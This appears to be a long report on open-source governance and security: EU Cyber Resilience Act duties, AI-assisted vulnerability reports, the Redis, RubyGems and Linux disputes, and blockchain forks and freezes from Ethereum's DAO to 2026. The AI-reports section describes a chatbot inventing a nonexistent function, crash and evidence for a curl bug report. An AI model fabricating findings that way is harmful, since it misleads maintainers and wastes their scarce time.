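OpenSSL published its Heartbleed fix six days after Google's report, and Log4j published its fix 16 days after Alibaba's report, but installing the fixes took much longer. A company that sells software usually knows who its customers are, but Log4j had no customer list, and many organisations had to search their own systems to find out whether they used it.

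### Who is responsible under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, puts most of the responsibility for open-source code on companies that make money from it. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises official guidance from July 2026 on how the duties are divided. Anyone who charges for an open-source program is its manufacturer and has the full set of duties. A company that builds someone else's free component into its own product must take due care over that component and is responsible for the product's security. A hobbyist who gives a program away has no duties, even if the project's website has a donation link and the donations exceed the costs.

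That would leave nobody responsible for many important programs, so the law created a new category called the open-source software steward. The European Commission describes a steward as an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it going. Stewards are typically foundations that host projects. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to have a written security policy and to cooperate with the authorities. A steward involved in developing the product must also report flaws that attackers are already using. If it provides systems for the product's development, it must report severe incidents affecting them. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules.

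Few of these duties applied in December 2026:

| Who | Main duties | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Secure design, due care over components, security fixes (usually for at least five years), reports of attacks | Reporting only, since 11 September 2026 |
| Steward | Security policy, cooperation with authorities, reports of attacks | None; they start on 11 December 2027 |
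| Individual giving software away | None | None |

A manufacturer that learns of an attack on its product must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. If the cause is a flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* states that stewards, like manufacturers, have had to report since September 2026. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the later date for stewards, which is safer to rely on because ENISA is the EU agency that runs the reporting system. The Linux Foundation's legal entities will file the reports for the projects they host, so those projects' maintainers won't need to become experts in EU law.

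The steward rules would not have covered xz as Collin ran it. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* notes that an individual cannot be a steward, and heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that most open-source projects have no company or foundation behind them. A project like xz would benefit only indirectly, through the companies that use it. According to the law firm BCLP, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maintainer and share details of any fix. This duty should bring maintainers some useful patches, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay them or help with everyday work.

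### AI tools and the flood of reports

AI has made it much easier to search for flaws. At first this mostly wasted maintainers' time. curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, used to pay people who reported security flaws, and some of them began submitting chatbot output without checking it. Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, examines one such report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The report attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist, and the chatbot had invented the crash and the technical evidence for it. curl stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026.

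The reports then improved. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as saying that the worthless ones had vanished within a few months and that curl was getting "really good security reports", almost all of them made with AI. He gave most of the credit to better tools rather than to the end of the payments, because maintainers of many other projects had seen the same change. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* quotes Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who dates the shift to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in the spring of 2026.

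Good reports take even longer to handle. A maintainer has to understand each one and decide whether the bug is a security risk, which AI tools still judge poorly. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours or days per report, while the fix is usually quick. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Torvalds called the Linux security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were running the same tools and reporting the same bugs.

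Duplicate findings also weaken the normal practice of keeping a flaw private until the developers have fixed it. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, told Elektroniktidningen's readers that he and others were giving this up because, if a widely available tool can find a flaw, someone else may publish it the next day. Attackers can use the same tools. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and in the core of Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each. Firefox is open source but Windows is not, so keeping source code secret did not prevent this.

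By June 2026, repair had fallen far behind discovery, according to Anthropic's own figures. Its model had scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and produced 23,019 findings, of which Anthropic estimated that 6,202 were serious. The company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. Some reports may have been too recent for the projects to have acted on them, but the gap is so large that finding more flaws would do little for security on its own.

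Stenberg's experience is not universal, because worthless reports are still a problem elsewhere. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026 after a surge of invalid ones, many of them apparently written by AI. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey in which the largest projects suffered most and their maintainers named burnout as their top concern. Burnout is itself a security problem, because an exhausted maintainer has good reason to accept help from a capable stranger, as Collin did.

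In response, GitHub now requires people who report a flaw to include a working demonstration that an attacker could exploit it. Torvalds asked people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation and write a patch too. Others are trying to give maintainers more help. Between May and July 2026, companies and foundations announced at least five joint projects to secure open-source code, and in July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme meant to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs.

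In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft tested one way to reduce the load on maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the two companies cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six projects. This spared volunteers the sorting, but maintainers still had to decide what to change in their code.

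## Control of open-source projects in the Redis, RubyGems and Linux disputes

People who fork an open-source project get its code but not its name or its registry. The Redis, RubyGems and Linux disputes of 2024 and 2025 show how much the right to fork helps people who object to how a project is run.

### Redis

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory, which lets busy websites fetch it much faster than from a disk. Salvatore Sanfilippo started the project in 2009, and the company that now owns it is also called Redis. In 2018, after putting some add-ons under more restrictive terms, the company promised that the core program would always keep its permissive BSD licence, according to the software analyst firm RedMonk (2024).

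Contributors from outside the company did much of the work on Redis. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted commits (recorded changes to the code) in the year before March 2024. Twelve regular contributors from other companies made 54% of them and six Redis employees made 28%, although the employees added far more lines of code. The company still had more control, since only two of the five maintainers worked elsewhere, according to Techzine.

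On 20 March 2024 the company behind Redis dropped the BSD licence for all future versions. Redis (2024) complained that most commercial sales of Redis went through the large cloud providers, while the company sponsored most of the development. Users of new versions could choose between two licences. One forbade them to sell the program as a hosted service, and the other allowed it only if they published the source code of everything used to run the service, including the backup software. The company admitted that Redis was no longer open source under the standard definition.

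The company behind Redis didn't need outside contributors' consent to release it on stricter terms, because the BSD licence is permissive. Amazon could also have sold a version on stricter terms, but only the company could call its version the next release of Redis. The company told others to keep the word "Redis" out of their product names.

The company could not withdraw the BSD licence from versions it had already released. Eight days after the licence change, the Linux Foundation (2024), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced Valkey, a fork of Redis 7.2.4. Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap backed it. Madelyn Olson, an Amazon engineer and former Redis maintainer, was one of its founders.

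Foster found that none of the 12 outside contributors made five or more commits to Redis in the next six months. Valkey had 29 contributors from ten companies over the same period, and 18 of them had worked on Redis before. Visser (2025), in *Community Erosion Post License Change*, found a smaller decline by counting everyone who had made at least one commit in the four months before the fork, including Redis employees. Nine of those 24 people stopped contributing.

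Valkey has kept its momentum, though its backers may exaggerate its lead. Visser, whose employer Percona sells support for Valkey, counted about 80 proposed changes a month for Valkey in 2025, compared with 42 for Redis. *Valkey turns two*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, also reports that Valkey accepts changes at nearly twice Redis's rate and has nearly twice as many active contributors. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found only a slight lead in commits and a gap in active contributors that was usually in single digits. Amazon, Google and Percona are RedMonk customers, so the firm had no obvious reason to understate Valkey's success. It also noted that Valkey, unlike most forks, had not declined soon after it started.

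Users moved from Redis to Valkey much less than contributors did. In a survey by the Django Software Foundation (2026) of people who use Django, a toolkit for building websites, 53% said they cached data in Redis and 7% in Valkey. In a broader survey by Stack Overflow (2025), 23.5% of developers wanted to work with Redis in the following year and 4.9% with Valkey.

By contrast, AWS reports that tens of thousands of customers who rent databases from it have moved hundreds of thousands of clusters, or groups of servers, to Valkey. Cloud.gov, the US government's cloud platform, has stopped offering Redis for new databases and requires existing users to switch by 15 January 2027, according to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey*. Cloud.gov's administrators can convert a database in place. Amazon already ran the service its customers used, so it didn't have to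 persuade each developer to look for a new program.

Redis became open source again in May 2025, when the company added the AGPL as a third licence option. The AGPL is a copyleft licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, the company's chief executive, Trollope (2025), wrote that the 2024 licence change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with the Redis community.

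Valkey probably contributed to this return, but it was not the only cause. Sanfilippo, who rejoined the company in late 2024 and blogs as antirez, wrote that many employees had preferred the AGPL even before the company chose the stricter terms. He argued for the AGPL again because programmers had never accepted the new licences as open.

The company did not restore the BSD terms, and it still requires contributors to sign an agreement about the use of their code. Drew DeVault, who ran a second fork called Redict, thinks this agreement could make another licence change easier. Root.cz's *Redict končí, jeho autor doporučuje přejít na Valkey* reports that Redict failed to attract enough contributors and has closed, and that DeVault advises its users to move to Valkey rather than back to Redis. Valkey was still releasing new versions in November 2026.

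### RubyGems

Programmers who use the Ruby language share code in packages called gems. They install gems with two free programs, RubyGems and Bundler, which download them from a registry, RubyGems.org. Ruby Central, a non-profit that began by organising conferences, had long helped to pay for the registry's hosting. After a merger in 2021, it also became the only funder of paid work on running the registry. A small group of maintainers developed the two programs, and Ruby Central paid some of them part-time.

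Ruby Central was responsible for the registry but did not control the shared GitHub account that held the code. Five other people had administrative rights over the account. Marty Haught, Ruby Central's open-source director, had none, so he could not remove anyone without asking one of the five.

Two of the five were André Arko, who led the projects, and Samuel Giddins, Ruby Central's security engineer. In August 2025 Giddins gave notice and Arko announced rv, a tool they were building together that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central had not known about rv and began planning to end both men's access.

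Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, reconstructs what happened next. On about 9 September a maintainer gave Haught control of the GitHub account and removed everyone else. Haught reportedly called this a mistake, and the maintainers had their access back by 15 September. They could then have removed Haught but did not. Martin Emde, one of the maintainers, proposed written rules for governing the projects. On 18 September Haught replied that the proposal was "a great start" and removed the administrators again the same day. Several paid contributors quit, including Ellen Dash, who publicly called it a hostile takeover.

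Ruby Central at first justified the removals mainly on security grounds. Its *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025) cited a duty to protect the supply chain, the shared code on which other programs depend. Its *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) gives more weight to a badly managed departure. The organisation had no written procedure for removing people who left, and it explained its actions poorly. It also distrusted Arko because he had offered to do $48,000-a-year on-call work in exchange for the registry's download logs, which contain personal information. A member of its open-source committee did not object to Arko contributing code but thought he should not own the account.

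The maintainers replied that Ruby Central had taken projects it never owned. Brockmeier found nothing in the 2021 merger agreement that gave it control of them. Some maintainers also believed that Shopify, a major sponsor, had demanded Arko's removal. A Ruby Central board member wrote that the organisation had to put controls in place by a deadline or lose funding, but its executive director denied that any funding depended on the removals. A former Shopify employee said two ex-colleagues had assured him that the company made no such threat. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

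Ruby Central had a reasonable case for deciding who could log in to the registry's servers, since it would have to answer for a break-in. But it didn't need to take over the code of RubyGems and Bundler to do that. It also carried out the security work badly. About two weeks after the removals, Arko discovered he could still get into the registry's systems, and told Haught.

On 17 October 2025 Ruby Central handed the code of RubyGems and Bundler to the team that develops the Ruby language, led by the language's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto. LWN (2025) quotes the team's promise to work closely with Ruby Central, which kept the registry. The former maintainers had lost control of both the code and the registry, and some of them set up a rival service, gem.coop. By March 2026 Ruby Central had written procedures for departures, and its open-source committee had shrunk to one member, who had joined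 after the removals and wrote the incident report.

### Why copying the code does not copy the registry

The software behind RubyGems.org is open source, so the former maintainers could legally run their own copy, but getting people to use it would be hard. The command that installs a gem contacts RubyGems.org unless someone has configured it to use another registry. Ruby projects also usually name the registry in the file that lists the gems they need. Moving the community to another registry would mean changing those settings on a vast number of machines.

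Gem developers would have to move too. A rival registry can copy every existing gem, but developers will keep publishing new versions to the old registry as long as most users are there. Until they switch, the rival depends on the old registry for those versions.

A registry also records who may publish under each name. That record is tied to private accounts, which the operator can't simply give to a competitor. If the competitor starts its own record, two unrelated people may claim the same name, and a user who draws on both registries could install the wrong program, which might be malicious. Somebody must also be on call when the service breaks or an attacker uploads malware. Haught put the RubyGems.org budget for 2025 at $1.4 million.

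Ruby Central used its control of the registry to revoke the maintainers' right to publish Bundler and the update package for RubyGems. The maintainers could still write improvements, but they could no longer release them under the names users knew. Amazon did not have this problem with Valkey, because it could deliver the program through its own cloud service.

### Linux

Control of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is more personal. A programmer who wants to change it emails a patch to the maintainers of the relevant part, such as a network card driver. If they accept the patch, they add it to their own copy of the kernel and usually pass it to a more senior maintainer, who gathers the changes for a whole area, such as networking. Every nine or ten weeks, the senior maintainers ask Linus Torvalds to merge the changes they have gathered. He spends two weeks doing this and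 then about seven weeks accepting mostly corrections before he releases the next version.

Torvalds can't read more than a small part of this code, so he delegates most decisions to maintainers he trusts. He can still refuse anything they send him, and the developers can't overrule him by vote. He also owns the "Linux" trademark.

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who manages the kernel's stable releases, removed about a dozen developers with apparent links to Russia from the list of maintainers. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and said that the developers could return if they provided enough documentation. Torvalds refused to reverse the change and dismissed many of the protesters as Russian trolls.

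James Bottomley, another senior kernel developer, gave a fuller explanation some days later. Lawyers had advised that anyone whose employer was on a US sanctions list, or was owned by a company on it, could not be a maintainer. The project had to comply because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. American law could therefore determine who held a position in Linux, even though no government owns or runs the project.

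The kernel's copyleft licence still allowed the Russians to copy, change and distribute the code, but they lost their place in the chain through which changes reach Torvalds. Russia's digital ministry talked of building a separate community of developers, but a Russian fork could not restore them to the official project or make anyone abroad use it.

The Linux kernel project had no written plan for replacing Torvalds until early 2026. In 2018 he took several weeks off to work on his abusive manner towards other developers, and Kroah-Hartman released version 4.19 in his place. The plan, now part of the kernel's documentation, applies if the people who run the official repository can't or won't continue. The organiser of the latest maintainers' summit must open a discussion among its invitees within 72 hours. The invitees then meet with the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board, and within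 two weeks they must tell the other developers what will happen next. The plan doesn't name a successor or give most contributors a vote, so a small group of senior developers would choose who runs the kernel next.

### When the threat to fork restrains a leader

A threat to fork a project is credible only if the dissenters could maintain the copy themselves. A few dozen engineers can maintain Redis, but a typical Linux release contains more than 10,000 changes, and a fork must keep merging them or fall behind. Many companies, including the makers of Android phones, maintain modified kernels, but they generally keep building on Torvalds's releases because doing all of that work themselves would cost far more.

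A fork also needs capable people who are free to work on it. The outside contributors to Redis had employers willing to pay them to work on Valkey. Foster's two other cases show that a fork's developers need not have contributed to the original project. Employees of Elastic and HashiCorp wrote nearly all the code of the search program Elasticsearch and the cloud-management program Terraform before those companies tightened their licences. None of the contributors to OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, had worked on the original, yet 31 people from 11 organisations contributed regularly in its first year. Redict had the code and a clear purpose, but not enough people. The RubyGems maintainers had the skills, but their walkout gave them little leverage because, by one critic's account, Shopify employees took over the on-call work.

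A leader who controls a project's name or means of distribution can keep most of its users even after losing most contributors. Ruby Central kept the registry and Redis kept its name, and most users stayed with both. The leaders of XFree86, which drew the graphics on many Linux computers, had no such protection. When they changed its licence in 2004, the companies and developers who used it endorsed a fork, X.Org, and the original project died out.

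These conditions make the threat credible, but they don't guarantee that a leader will give way. Redis faced companies with ample money, experienced engineers and their own distribution, and it changed the licence anyway. If Trollope's account is accurate, Redis made the change to push Amazon and Google into maintaining their own version, so a threat to leave would have done little to restrain it. The company may have misjudged the consequences, however. Foster cites an earlier RedMonk analysis that found no evidence that such licence changes had improved companies' financial results, and both Elastic and Redis later added an open-source licence again.

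A successful fork does not necessarily spread power widely. Amazon started OpenSearch, the fork of Elasticsearch, and in its first year a handful of Amazon employees wrote 80% of the added lines. The figure fell to 63% in the last year before Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation. Valkey began under the foundation and has a broader base, but RedMonk counted 30 contributors from Amazon, many more than from any other identified company. Amazon strongly influences what Valkey's developers work on, but it could not close future versions under the Valkey name on its own, as Redis did with its own software.

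### How written authority changes over time

Emde's proposal for RubyGems was an attempt to put authority in writing before anyone disputed it. Many projects do this in a public file, and GitHub keeps every version. Noori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected such files from 710 projects, covering 2013 to 2022, for *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects*. They could compare an early and a late version for 637 projects, but in most of these both versions dated from the same day. Their findings on change come from the 279 projects whose versions dated from different days, and each measure uses only the projects with enough text.

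A program broke each file into statements about who may or must do what. In "the technical committee must ratify the roadmap", the committee is the role and ratifying is the action. Between the two versions, the average number of distinct roles rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of actions from 3.86 to 4.46. Longer files would mention more of both, so the researchers also compared equal numbers of statements from each version. The increases then shrank to a little over 0.2 each.

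They then measured how evenly each file spread its statements among the roles, using entropy:

H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub>

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of statements that concern role k. A file scores 0 if all its statements concern the project leader, 1 if they are divided equally between two roles, and 2 if they are divided equally among four. The average score rose from 1.78 to 1.87 for roles and from 1.91 to 1.98 for actions. The proportions of "may", "should" and "must" hardly changed.

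On paper, projects tend to recognise more kinds of participant as they age and to divide the rules a little more evenly among them. These changes are small, and the written rules may not match how a project is run. A file may give a committee new duties while one person keeps the password to the main account. RubyGems and Bundler both had written policies before September 2025, but Ruby Central still removed the people who had been following them.

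Projects that build open language models also admit more people over time, but usually after making the main decisions. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 such projects. A small, selected group generally did the early work, and outsiders could adapt the model or report problems once it was public. One exception was BigScience, which brought together more than 1,000 contributors to develop its BLOOM model. Usually, though, outsiders can change their own copies but have little say in how the developer trains the original.

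## The Ethereum split of 2016 and the Bitcoin split of 2017

Linux has Linus Torvalds to settle disputes, and RubyGems had an organisation that held the passwords. The designers of Bitcoin and Ethereum wanted nobody in that position, but both networks faced decisions that somebody had to make. Ethereum split in 2016 when its users disagreed over whether to undo a theft, and Bitcoin split in 2017 when its users disagreed over how many payments its ledger should hold.

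### How an attacker drained The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. People bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and the token holders were to vote on which projects got the money. According to the law firm Bressler, the DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens between 30 April and 28 May 2016 for about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million. The ether it raised was roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence.

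An investor who disliked the fund's decisions could leave by "splitting", which moved the investor's share of the ether into a new child fund with the same rules. The flaw was that the fund's program made the payment before updating the investor's balance. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program, which runs when the payment arrives. The attacker wrote one that responded to each payment by requesting another before the fund's program updated the balance.

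Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares this to a cash machine that lets a customer make several withdrawals before it updates the account. Suppose a fund holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker:

| Step | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether left in the fund | Ether paid to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| The attacker asks for 10; the fund checks the balance and pays | 10 | 90 | 10 |
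| The attacker's program asks again before the fund has updated the balance | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| It asks a third time | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| It stops asking, and the fund finally updates the balance | 0 | 70 | 30 |

If the fund had set the balance to zero before paying, the second request would have failed.

People had been worrying about weaknesses in the code since late May, and the attack began on 17 June 2016. Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws* reports that it took 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund's total. The stolen ether went into a new child fund, where everyone could see it but nobody could withdraw it for about 27 days. The designers had included this period so that other investors could join, and it happened to give Ethereum's developers time to respond.

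### The failed soft fork and the hard fork

Programmers calling themselves Robin Hood used the same flaw to take the ether still in The DAO before another thief could. Fortune (2016) describes this rescue as partly successful. It protected most of the money but did not recover the 3.6 million stolen ether.

The developers first planned a soft fork, which tightens the rules in a way that old software still accepts. Miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds. On 24 June, Szilágyi (2016) asked Ethereum's users in *DAO Wars* what they thought of the idea. Many had already called for a hard fork, but he warned that nobody fully understood what that would involve.

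A few days later, outside researchers found a serious problem with the soft fork. A miner has to run a transaction to find out whether it touches The DAO, and normally collects a fee for the work. Under the new rule, the miner would have to discard a forbidden transaction and collect no fee. An attacker could therefore keep every miner busy without paying, by sending long calculations that touched The DAO only at the end. The developers dropped the plan, which left them about three weeks to prepare a hard fork.

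The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that paid many of the developers, did not want to be seen as deciding whether to fork. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the foundation's blog, that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision. Geth, the program that most operators ran, let each of them choose a side but supported the fork by default, so the foundation's programmers had more influence than the post suggests.

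They based that default on Carbonvote, a website that counted the ether on each side rather than the number of voters. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* gives the result as 87% in favour. Only 5% to 6% of all ether took part, so the people who voted for the fork held less than 5% of it. The vote could show that the fork's opponents had not organised a large vote against it, but not what most holders wanted.

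The fork took place on 20 July, a day before the developers' deadline. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 12 million ether moved from the attacker's and the rescuers' funds into a recovery contract, and that roughly 85% of miners followed the new rules. Investors could then exchange their tokens for ether. The fork left everybody else's transactions in place, although some writers describe it as a rollback. The Ethereum Foundation's official specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, lists only a transfer from certain accounts to the recovery contract.

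Some miners went on using the old rules, and their chain became Ethereum Classic. On 24 July the exchange Poloniex began trading its coins, so miners could sell what they earned on a chain that many people had expected to die within days. Two days later Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, announced that the foundation would put its resources into the forked chain, and added that it had never opposed other people using the code to run their own chains. Everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both chains, and the attacker still had the stolen coins on the old one.

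### "Code is law" and the case for reversal

Opponents of the fork argued that "code is law", meaning that whatever a smart contract's program allows is what its users have agreed to. The DAO's terms supported this view by stating that the code took precedence over any description of it. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker cited those terms to argue that the ether was lawfully theirs.

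The more serious argument was that if a majority can cancel one transaction, it can cancel others, and powerful people will ask it to. People put contracts on a blockchain so that no bank, court or government can interfere with them. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* adds the objection that it was unfair to bail out one application at the expense of the principle on which everyone else had joined.

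Supporters of the fork replied that this was plainly a theft, whatever the terms allowed. They also argued that the thief would own about 4% of all ether, and so would have power over the ledger once Ethereum moved to proof of stake, as planned. The network was only a year old and might not have survived such a loss. Because the thief had not yet passed the ether to anyone else, the developers could return it without taking anything from an innocent person.

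Ethereum did not go on to reverse one loss after another, as critics had feared it would. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many digital wallets relied on, locking up about 514,000 ether. Parity, the company behind the wallets, wanted a hard fork to release it. The case for a fork was arguably stronger than it had been for The DAO, since there was no thief and releasing the ether would not take money from anyone, but ether holders voted against it in 2018. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from an exchange called Bybit. Some people called for a reversal, but Ethereum developers answered that the thieves were already moving the coins, so undoing the theft would also undo many other people's trades. The 27-day delay had made The DAO theft unusually easy to reverse. The Parity case suggests that being easy to fix was not enough, and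 that Ethereum's users had become less willing to risk a split after 2016.

"Code is law" worked poorly on Ethereum Classic, the chain that kept to it. A proof-of-work ledger is hard to alter only if altering it takes more computing power than an attacker can get, and Ethereum Classic had few miners. Attackers outpaced them and rewrote parts of the ledger in January 2019 and three times in August 2020 to spend the same coins twice. Ethereum Classic's users would not edit a contract's result, but they were willing to change the network's own code, for example to cap the supply of coins in 2017.

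The claim that the fork saved Ethereum is harder to test. Ethereum became the second-largest cryptocurrency while Ethereum Classic stayed small, but most of the developers and companies had gone with the forked chain, so it would probably have outperformed Ethereum Classic anyway. Ethereum's growth does count against the prediction that people would stop trusting a ledger once somebody had edited it.

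### Freezes and reversals in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks have intervened much faster. Sui is a proof-of-stake blockchain that opened in 2023. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, and moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum. Sui's validators froze the other $162 million within hours by ignoring every transaction from the attacker's accounts. A transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators with two-thirds of the staked coins, so validators with slightly more than a third can block it by withholding approval.

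The validators then voted on whether to take the coins back, and those with 90.9% of the stake were in favour. An upgrade let the network move the coins, without the attacker's signature, into a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security company jointly controlled. Sui's validators took about a week to decide, compared with almost five weeks for Ethereum in 2016.

Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, used a cruder method. On 30 August 2026 a thief took $74 million from Tectonic, a lending service that runs on Cronos. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) describes how the validators responded by discarding 11,000 blocks, which erased nearly two hours of everybody's transactions. A trader who had handed over goods for coins during that time would have lost both.

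The largest case began on 29 October 2026, when an attacker withdrew about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update* blamed, provisionally, an engineer's compromised laptop. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that the coins were spread over ten blockchains and that most of them moved in about 20 minutes. Whether anyone could stop them depended on what kind of coin they were:

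| Who could act | What they froze |
|---|---|
| Tether, a company | Over $1.57 billion of its dollar token, USDT |
| Circle, a company | Over $800 million of its dollar token, USDC |
| Ripple and World Liberty Financial, companies | About $300 million of their dollar tokens |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token |
| Polygon's block producers | 46.6 million POL, Polygon's own token |
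| Nobody | More than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, remained with the attacker |

Measured by value, companies that issue stablecoins did nearly all the freezing. Stablecoins are tokens that the issuer promises to exchange for dollars. Each company can block any account from using the token it issues without anyone's vote, even if the account's owner has stolen nothing.

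Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, has written rules for emergencies. Its token holders elect a council of 12, and nine members can act without a vote by token holders. The council moved the stolen coins out of the attacker's reach at 00:08 UTC on 30 October. Returning them to Binance takes much longer. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* explains that token holders had to approve the return in a vote due to end on 4 December, and that nobody may carry it out while a court order forbids it. A court in Abu Dhabi had already issued an injunction naming the Arbitrum Foundation. Binance promised to pay unlimited legal costs for the council members. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported votes in favour totalling 160.6 million ARB, above the 150 million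 needed for a valid result.

This division of labour seems sensible. A freeze must be quick to be useful, and a mistaken one does limited harm if somebody can lift it. Giving the money to a new owner is much harder to undo, so it can wait for a vote and a judge's ruling.

Polygon had no comparable council. Its validators elect a few operators to produce blocks, and all of these operators blocked five accounts at the request of Binance and Polymarket, a betting site that thieves had also robbed. CryptoPotato's *Polygon Eyes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49 Million POL* describes the weaknesses of this filter. It did not cover every type of transaction, and an operator had to restart its software to load a new list. Somebody attempted a transaction with a fee of about 219,450 POL, and somebody allegedly offered validators cash to let one through. Polygon's developers therefore proposed a hard fork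 that would set the five balances to zero and credit the two companies, much as Ethereum's fork had done for The DAO's investors. EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026) gives 10 December as the target date for the main network.

### Bitcoin's block size limit

Bitcoin's users disagreed about capacity rather than theft. In 2010 Satoshi Nakamoto limited each block, or batch of transactions, to one megabyte. Miners add a block about every ten minutes. If a typical transaction takes 400 bytes, a block holds 2,500, and the network can process about four payments a second. FullyCrypto's *What Was the Bitcoin New York Agreement?* dates the argument over the limit to 2011, when people began to realise that growing use would make payments slow and expensive.

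Bigger blocks would have made room for more payments, but they would also have raised the cost of running a node, a computer that checks every block against the rules. One-megabyte blocks add about 53 gigabytes a year to the ledger (144 blocks a day for 365 days), while eight-megabyte blocks would add about 420. Each node also has to download this data and pass it on. Both sides could fairly claim to be defending decentralisation. Because people who can't afford a node must trust somebody else's, supporters of small blocks feared that a few companies would end up checking blocks for everyone. Supporters of big blocks replied that high fees would drive ordinary people off the ledger and into accounts with those same companies.

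The developers of Bitcoin Core, the program that most nodes ran, preferred an upgrade called Segregated Witness, or SegWit. It moves the signatures that authorise payments into a separate part of the block, where they count less towards the size limit. Bitcoin Magazine put the resulting capacity at two to four megabytes. SegWit was a soft fork, so old nodes could keep working. But under the developers' plan it would take effect only if miners signalled support in 95% of blocks in a two-week period, and they did so in far fewer.

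### The New York Agreement and Bitcoin Cash

In 2016 some miners and developers met in Hong Kong and agreed to adopt both SegWit and a larger block. They missed both deadlines, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's New Scaling 'Agreement'*. Companies tried again on 23 May 2017. LearnBitcoin's *New York Agreement (NYA)* lists 58 signatories in 22 countries, who claimed the support of about 83% of mining power. No Bitcoin Core developers signed.

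Zander (2017), in *Barry Silbert segwit agreement*, set out the agreement's two terms for the developers' mailing list. SegWit would take effect once 80% of mining power supported it, and a hard fork to two-megabyte blocks would follow within six months. With SegWit's discount for signatures, the hard fork would have allowed blocks of up to eight megabytes in total. People called the plan SegWit2x. Some signatories took the agreement to mean that both changes would come together.

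According to Atlas21, Adam Back, who ran the Bitcoin company Blockstream, complained that "a small group of CEOs" had made a pact in a hotel room and tried to impose it on everyone. Others found the long stalemate reassuring. A speaker in *Consensus 2017 Can Bitcoin Scale*, a panel discussion at the conference where the companies announced their deal, was glad that nobody had been able to settle the question in a weekend, saying this proved Bitcoin was independent.

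Meanwhile, some users had set the miners a deadline. According to Bitcoin Magazine (2017), they planned a user-activated soft fork for 1 August. From that day, their nodes would reject any block that did not signal support for SegWit. A miner who ignored the deadline could still produce blocks, but some users and exchanges might refuse the coins earned. If enough of them refused, Bitcoin would split.

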